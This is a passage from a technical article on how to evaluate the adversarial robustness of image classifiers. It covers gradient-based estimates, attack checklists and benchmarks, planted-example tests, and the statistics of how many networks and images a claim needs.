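Lᵢ is the largest gradient of the difference z_y − z_i anywhere near the picture. The formula would give a proven lower bound if this maximum were known, but CLEVER estimates it by applying the statistics of extreme values to gradients at random nearby points. Suppose the difference is 2 and the estimate is 40. The estimated distance is then 0.05, about 13/255. If the gradient reaches 100 at an unsampled point, the guaranteed distance is only 0.02, about 5/255.

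Gradient masking can make this error unlimited. If a network rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, so the estimated distance is infinite even if a small change crosses a rounding step and alters the label. Ian Goodfellow raised this objection in 2018.

### Structural Gradient Alignment

Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* in November, uses the pattern of the gradient instead of its size. The idea is that a robust network responds to the outlines of objects, while a fragile one responds to scattered details. The basic version works as follows:

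1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a picture, treating the network's own answer as the correct label.
2. Reduce the gradient to its signs and turn them into a grey image.
3. Smooth the picture and the grey image, and mark the strongest edges in each.
4. Score how well the two sets of edges overlap, and average the scores over ten pictures.

The pictures can be unlabelled and unrelated to the network's task. Wang and colleagues used faces and scenes to rank 38 systems in four groups, then compared each ranking with one from a 50-step PGD attack. The table gives the share of pairs of systems ordered the same way in both rankings, averaged over faces and scenes, where guessing would give 50%.

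| Group | Systems | SGA | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, ℓ2 | 13 | 96.4% | 88.2% |
| Image classifiers, ℓ∞ | 14 | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Vision-language classifiers | 7 | 78.5% | 73.3% |
| Language models that answer questions about pictures | 5 | 73.1% | 43.0% |

The average for SGA is 83.7%. When the team shuffled the positions of the gradient values, the average fell to 62.1%, so much of the information is in the spatial pattern. SGA ranked all 14 classifiers in the ℓ∞ group in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on 1,000 pictures for one of them. Wang and colleagues recommend SGA as a first screening before full attacks, and do not treat the attack-based rankings as the truth.

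That agreement cannot rule out gradient masking. If PGD overrates a masked network, a measure that also overrates it will agree with PGD more than one that correctly ranks it low. Masking would also have been hard to detect among the networks tested. In the ℓ∞ group, PGD and AutoAttack ranked only 3 of 91 pairs of networks differently, so the group contained few if any networks that PGD badly misjudged relative to the others.

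PGD ranks one vision-language classifier first of seven, while SGA usually ranks it fifth. Moving only that model to fifth in the PGD ranking would raise the agreement on face pictures from 80% to 97%. Either PGD failed to find the model's adversarial examples or SGA's ranking of it is wrong, and only a stronger attack or a proof could show which.

SGA avoids CLEVER's simplest failure. A gradient of zero has no edges, so its overlap with the picture is zero and the network looks fragile. But a gradient can follow the outlines of objects and still not lead to adversarial examples. A 2020 defence called Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks trains a network so that its gradients resemble natural pictures. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 93.79% on clean images and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Its SGA score is unknown because it is a CIFAR-10 network and Wang and colleagues tested ImageNet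 classifiers, but it would be a good test of the measure.

The network family may also affect the score. Wang and colleagues found that ResNets, ConvNeXts and Swin transformers have fairly continuous gradient patterns, while those of plain vision transformers and XCiTs break up along the patches. Within each family, SGA agreed with PGD on at least 97% of pairs for the first three families and on 78% to 94% for the other two, although most of these groups had only two or three networks. A plain transformer could therefore score below a ResNet because its gradient is patchy, even if it is just as hard to attack.

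## How broad an evaluation must be

The evidence a robustness claim needs depends on how much the claim covers. "This trained network resists these attacks" covers a single set of weights. "This method helps residual networks on CIFAR" also covers networks nobody has trained yet, and "this method helps image classifiers" extends to future designs. In the table, entries marked † come from published guidance, mainly the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The rest are inferences from the re-tests and controlled comparisons.

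| | One network resists the stated attacks | The method helps residual networks on CIFAR | The method helps image classifiers generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | The network itself, with published code and weights† | At least five residual networks of different depth, width and block design, each trained with and without the method from several random seeds | At least five families, including one that played no part in designing the method |
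| Datasets | The one in the claim | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR, full-size ImageNet and a dataset unlike either |
| Threat model | A stated limit, and an attacker who knows the defence† | The same limit for every network | Several norms, plus rotations, shifts, common corruptions and noise† |
| Attacks | Each stated attack, run until doubling the steps makes no difference† | AutoAttack, plus an attack adapted to the method†, on every network | The same attacks, re-tuned for each family |

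The claim in the first column does not cover untried attacks. Most readers want to know about those too, in which case the evaluator needs an adaptive attack even for a single network. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one "of very limited utility".

### The 2019 checklist

The checklist has three groups of items. The first covers flaws that can invalidate a claim, such as a missing threat model or an attack that ignores part of the defence. The second covers common pitfalls. Under it, an evaluation should include at least one gradient-free attack, one attack that uses only the predicted class, and a transfer attack from a network as similar as possible to the defended one. The third applies to fewer defences and includes trying a new attack on defences already known to be broken.

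According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while gradient-free attacks can need over 100,000 queries. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it.

Counting how many of the checklist's items a paper meets is a poor way to grade it, because the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could meet every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not meet them all, though it was among the strongest defences known at the time.

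Publishing code matters because independent tests are slow and rare. The team that re-tested nine conference defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one set out to re-test earlier ones.

### Finding faults in an attack

The six indicators of attack failure by Pintor and colleagues come with an order of use that puts cheap checks first:

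1. On about ten pictures, check for missing or zero gradients and for a loss that jumps between nearly identical pictures. Repair these faults with BPDA or averaging.
2. Run the attack on all the pictures.
3. Check whether the attack discarded a successful picture, stopped before it converged, or fooled only a simplified copy of the defence. Fix the fault and repeat the attack on the affected pictures.
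4. If the attack still fails, run it with an unlimited budget on about ten pictures. If that fails too, change the loss.

This was tried on defences with known flaws, using 100 images for each. The table gives robust accuracy for six of these defences. The first three attacks on JPEG compression were transfer attacks.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After repairs |
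|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The DLR loss, which avoids the vanishing gradients of overconfident networks, did much worse than cross-entropy on two defences that reject suspicious images. In deep neural rejection, the scores of unusual images are nearly equal, so the denominator of the loss is close to zero. An evaluator should therefore run attacks with both losses.

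The indicators gave no warnings for the two controls, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. But they detect only known kinds of failure, and Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack may still succeed when none is triggered.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test. They alter the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it:

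1. Around one test picture, draw many random points well inside the perturbation budget and a few on its edge.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the features that reach its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new two-class layer, trained to separate the inner points from the edge points perfectly. Each edge point is now an adversarial example for the original picture.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network.
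5. For comparison, try about as many random changes as the attack made queries.

The score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. A passing score is at least 0.95 and well above the score of the random changes. The team also scales the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old layer's, because extreme logits alone can make an attack fail.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. The attack in one evaluation scored only 0.04, which the team traced to code that let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they stopped the statistics from changing and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

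Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but used the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not reveal this flaw because the altered network makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random changes found them over 75% of the time.

Results on the restricted hidden space defence give some evidence that the test measures attack strength. The original PGD attack left the defence with 32.3% accuracy, Auto-PGD with 8.2% and FAB with 0.7%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the planted examples harder to find, only FAB kept finding all of them. But all 13 defences turned out to be weak, so the study can't show how often the test would wrongly reject a sound evaluation of a robust network.

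The test should be particularly useful for comparing network families. It requires only that a network's last layer be linear, as it is in most ResNets, transformers and state space models. An evaluator could check that PGD finds planted examples equally well in a ResNet and a transformer before drawing conclusions from the difference between their scores.

### Faulty attack software

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each the same maximum number of passes through the network. For each attack they plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. They also plot a combined curve that uses the smallest successful change found by any attack on each picture. An attack's optimality is

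ξ = ( ρ·ε₀ − A ) / ( ρ·ε₀ − A* )

where ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ the smallest budget at which the combined attacks fool the network on every picture, and A and A* the areas under the attack's own curve and the combined curve up to ε₀. Suppose the clean accuracy is 90% and the combined curve falls in a straight line to zero at ε₀, while one attack's curve falls in a straight line to 30%. The areas are 0.45ε₀ and 0.60ε₀, so the attack's optimality is 0.30/0.45, or 67%. The final score averages this over several networks, because an attack may suit one network and do badly on others.

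*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that covers 102 attack implementations and nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the optimality of Auto-PGD was 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Two studies that report accuracy "under Auto-PGD" may therefore have used attacks of very different strength, and readers can tell only if the studies name the library and settings.

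An attack's optimality is relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, all of which use gradients. If a network masks its gradients from all of them, the combined curve is too high as well, so a weak attack can get a high score.

### Longer attacks can change the ranking

Running an attack for too few steps can distort comparisons between networks even when the software works. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pre-trained networks, including ResNets, ConvNeXts, an MLP-Mixer and several kinds of transformer. They trained a new last layer for each network on 100 ImageNet classes, then compared 10-step and 200-step PGD at the same ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

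After 10 steps, ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the pictures it had initially classified correctly, but after 200 steps it classified only 8.4% correctly. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller vision transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points between 10 and 200 steps. Across the 42 networks, the score after 10 steps had a Spearman correlation of −0.006 with the later drop, so it did not predict which networks would lose the most.

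Another quantity from the short attack did predict the collapse. The team calls it drift:

drift = ( D₁₀ − D₁ ) / L

D₁₀ and D₁ are the reductions in the margin after ten steps and after one, and L is the reduction that the gradient at the original picture predicts. High drift means that later steps reduced the margin much more than the first did, which suggests that more steps would reduce it further. A network's median drift correlated with its later loss (correlation 0.811).

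Using drift to choose which networks get the long attack could save computation. The short attack took 2.15 GPU-hours for the whole pool, and the long one took 41.03. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points under the long attack. If an evaluator could run it on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17, while choosing those with the highest scores would find 5. A random choice would find between 4 and 5 on average. If every network took equally long to attack, running the short attack on all 42 and the long one on 11 would take about 13 GPU-hours.

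The 42 networks were not adversarially trained. Huang and colleagues also tested four that were, and none lost accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps. But a budget of 0.25 was a weak test of these networks, because their margins were far larger than the reduction the gradient predicted. It is still unknown whether longer attacks would change the ranking of adversarially trained networks at the usual budgets.

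### Several kinds of change

A defence that helps against one type of attack may not help against others. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including norm-limited changes, spatial distortions and colour shifts, at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 evaluations.

Hard attacks lower every model's accuracy, so the benchmark divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that adversarial training reaches against that attack. It reports the average and the lowest of these ratios. Defences had made progress on average, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. The worst case depends on the maximum attack strengths included, since any classifier fails if the changes to its input are large enough.

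Dai and colleagues also found that trends seen with one attack do not always hold across several attacks. The gap between the average and worst case varies with the models and attacks. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports a 23.5-point gap for leading CIFAR-10 models.

None of this refutes a claim limited to one norm. A successful rotation attack on a network defended under the ℓ∞ norm is useful to know about, but it contradicts only a broader claim.

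### How many networks

If a method has no real effect, it is as likely to lower robust accuracy as to raise it on each architecture. The probability that it raises robust accuracy on all of n independent architectures is then 1/2ⁿ, which is the p-value of a one-sided sign test.

| Architectures | Probability of gains on all | Probability of gains on all, or all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
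| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

A useless method would therefore show gains on both a VGG and a ResNet a quarter of the time. Gains on five architectures out of five meet the usual 5% standard. If the method fails on one architecture, the study needs gains on seven out of eight. The test ignores the size of the gains, so a large and consistent improvement is better evidence than these figures suggest.

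Showing that a method's successes are not due to chance is also a weaker result than showing that the method helps generally. If a method fails on a share q of all architectures, it succeeds on all five of a randomly chosen set with probability (1 − q)⁵. This probability stays above 5% until q reaches about 45%, so five successes are compatible with failure on almost half of all architectures. Ruling out failure on 5% or more of architectures by the same standard would take 59 successes in a row.

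These calculations assume independent architectures, and variants of one family are not independent. If a method works because skip connections carry gradients past a troublesome layer, it will probably work on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 alike, and the second and third successes add little. When every pair of results has correlation r, the average of n results is only as precise as the average of

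n / ( 1 + (n − 1)r )

independent ones. With r = 0.8, five variants are worth 1.2 independent architectures, and no number of variants is worth more than 1.25.

If the 42 networks in the study were independent, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.811. Huang and colleagues instead resampled the seven families as whole units and got an interval of 0.42 to 0.95, more than twice as wide.

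Whether variants of an architecture count separately depends on the claim being tested. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 count as two examples if the claim is about residual networks, but as closer to one if it is about image classifiers.

Holding out a whole family tests a general claim better than adding variants does. Researchers could develop the method on ResNets and Swin transformers, fix its settings, and then test it on a state space model they have not used before. This resembles the situation of someone who adopts the method for a new design. Holding out one ResNet while developing on others mostly tests whether the method works on more ResNets. The baseline needs as much tuning on the new family as the method gets, because a training recipe can matter more than the architecture. The new family should also differ in ways likely to affect the method. For example, a ConvNeXt with constant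 resolution responded to training changes more like a vision transformer than like an ordinary ConvNeXt.

### How many pictures

A robust accuracy p measured on N randomly chosen pictures has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / N )

For a score of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and 0.5 with 10,000. The 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so with 1,000 pictures it runs from about 47% to 53%, and many published gains are smaller than this margin.

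Comparing two networks on the same pictures is more precise than the separate errors suggest, because pictures that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If b pictures survive only on the first network and c only on the second, the standard error of the difference is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

Suppose 8% of pictures survive only with a new method and 6% only without it, a gain of two points.

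| Pictures | Standard error of a 50% score | Standard error of the two-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On 1,000 images, the gain is less than twice its standard error and could easily be due to chance, whereas on 10,000 it is more than five times its standard error. Researchers can calculate this only if they keep the result for every image, which they also need to combine attacks.

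Testing on more images reduces only sampling error. It does not correct for a weak attack, which inflates the score by the same amount on average regardless of the number of images, or for variation between training runs. Two TRADES runs that differed only in their random seed scored 20.3% and 10.4% under AutoAttack, a gap many times the sampling error.

### The cost, and an order of tests

The usual objection to broad evaluation is the computing time it takes. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the SGA measure, report that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, to test one model based on the large Swin-L transformer on 1,000 pictures. At that rate, the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set would take over 11 days. Testing one network of that size from each of five families, with and without a method, would take 54 hours on 1,000 pictures, and using three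 random seeds would triple that.

Most evaluations need far less. CIFAR images and networks are much smaller, and even adversarial training took under two hours per run for the tiny networks of NAS-RobBench-201. A small sample is also enough to reveal a large error. If a paper reports 60% robust accuracy and the true figure is 30%, about 30 of 100 images will survive a good attack, which is six standard errors below the reported figure. An evaluator needs thousands of images only to confirm a small gain.

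The order of the tests matters as well. If tests are independent and the evaluator stops at the first failure, the cheapest order on average starts with the test that has the highest chance of finding a failure per hour. Suppose a six-minute check finds a fault in 30% of evaluations and a 5.4-hour attack suite finds one in 60%. Running the check first takes 3.9 hours on average, and running the suite first takes 5.4. By that reasoning, a sensible order is:

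1. Check gradients, loss stability and unlimited budgets on ten pictures.
2. Run the planted-example test on each family in the study.
3. On 100 pictures, run PGD with two losses and double the steps until accuracy stops falling. Try Square Attack and a transfer attack on the pictures that survive.
4. Write an adaptive attack and run it on the same 100 pictures.
5. Train one small network from a different family, with and without the method, and repeat the steps above.
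6. Run AutoAttack and the adaptive attack on 1,000 pictures, or on the full test set if the gain is only a few points.
7. Test the finished method on the family held out from its development.

The adaptive attack takes mostly expert time, though AutoAdvExBench showed in 2025 that AI agents can do part of the work. An evaluation should test small networks from a second family before larger ones from the first, because if a method fails to carry over, the failure will probably appear in those small networks and take far less compute to find.

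### The case for narrow studies

If journals required every study to test five network families on full-size ImageNet, only well-funded laboratories could publish on robustness. Journals would also lose studies that need only one small network, such as those that refute a general claim with a single counterexample.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested one small convolutional network design on Fashion-MNIST, with three random seeds. It recorded how the loss and the direction of the gradient changed during PGD, and found similar patterns in adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy. That is enough to show that these measurements can't replace attack results in general, but showing that some other measurement can would require a broader evaluation.

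Small studies can also add up to broad evidence if they use different networks, but they tend to use the same ones. Croce and colleagues noted that researchers routinely tested new attacks on the public models of Mądry and colleagues, and warned that two models per dataset were too few and that some attacks might already be overfitted to them. Defences developed on ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 may also be overfitted to those networks. Another result on either network adds less evidence than a careful test on a design that few people have tried.

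A paper's claims should be no broader than its evidence. One laboratory can support the claim that a defense "raises AutoAttack accuracy by two points on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255", and another can check it. If the paper instead says, based on the same experiment, that the defense "improves adversarial robustness", readers can't tell from the claim which networks and attacks it covers.
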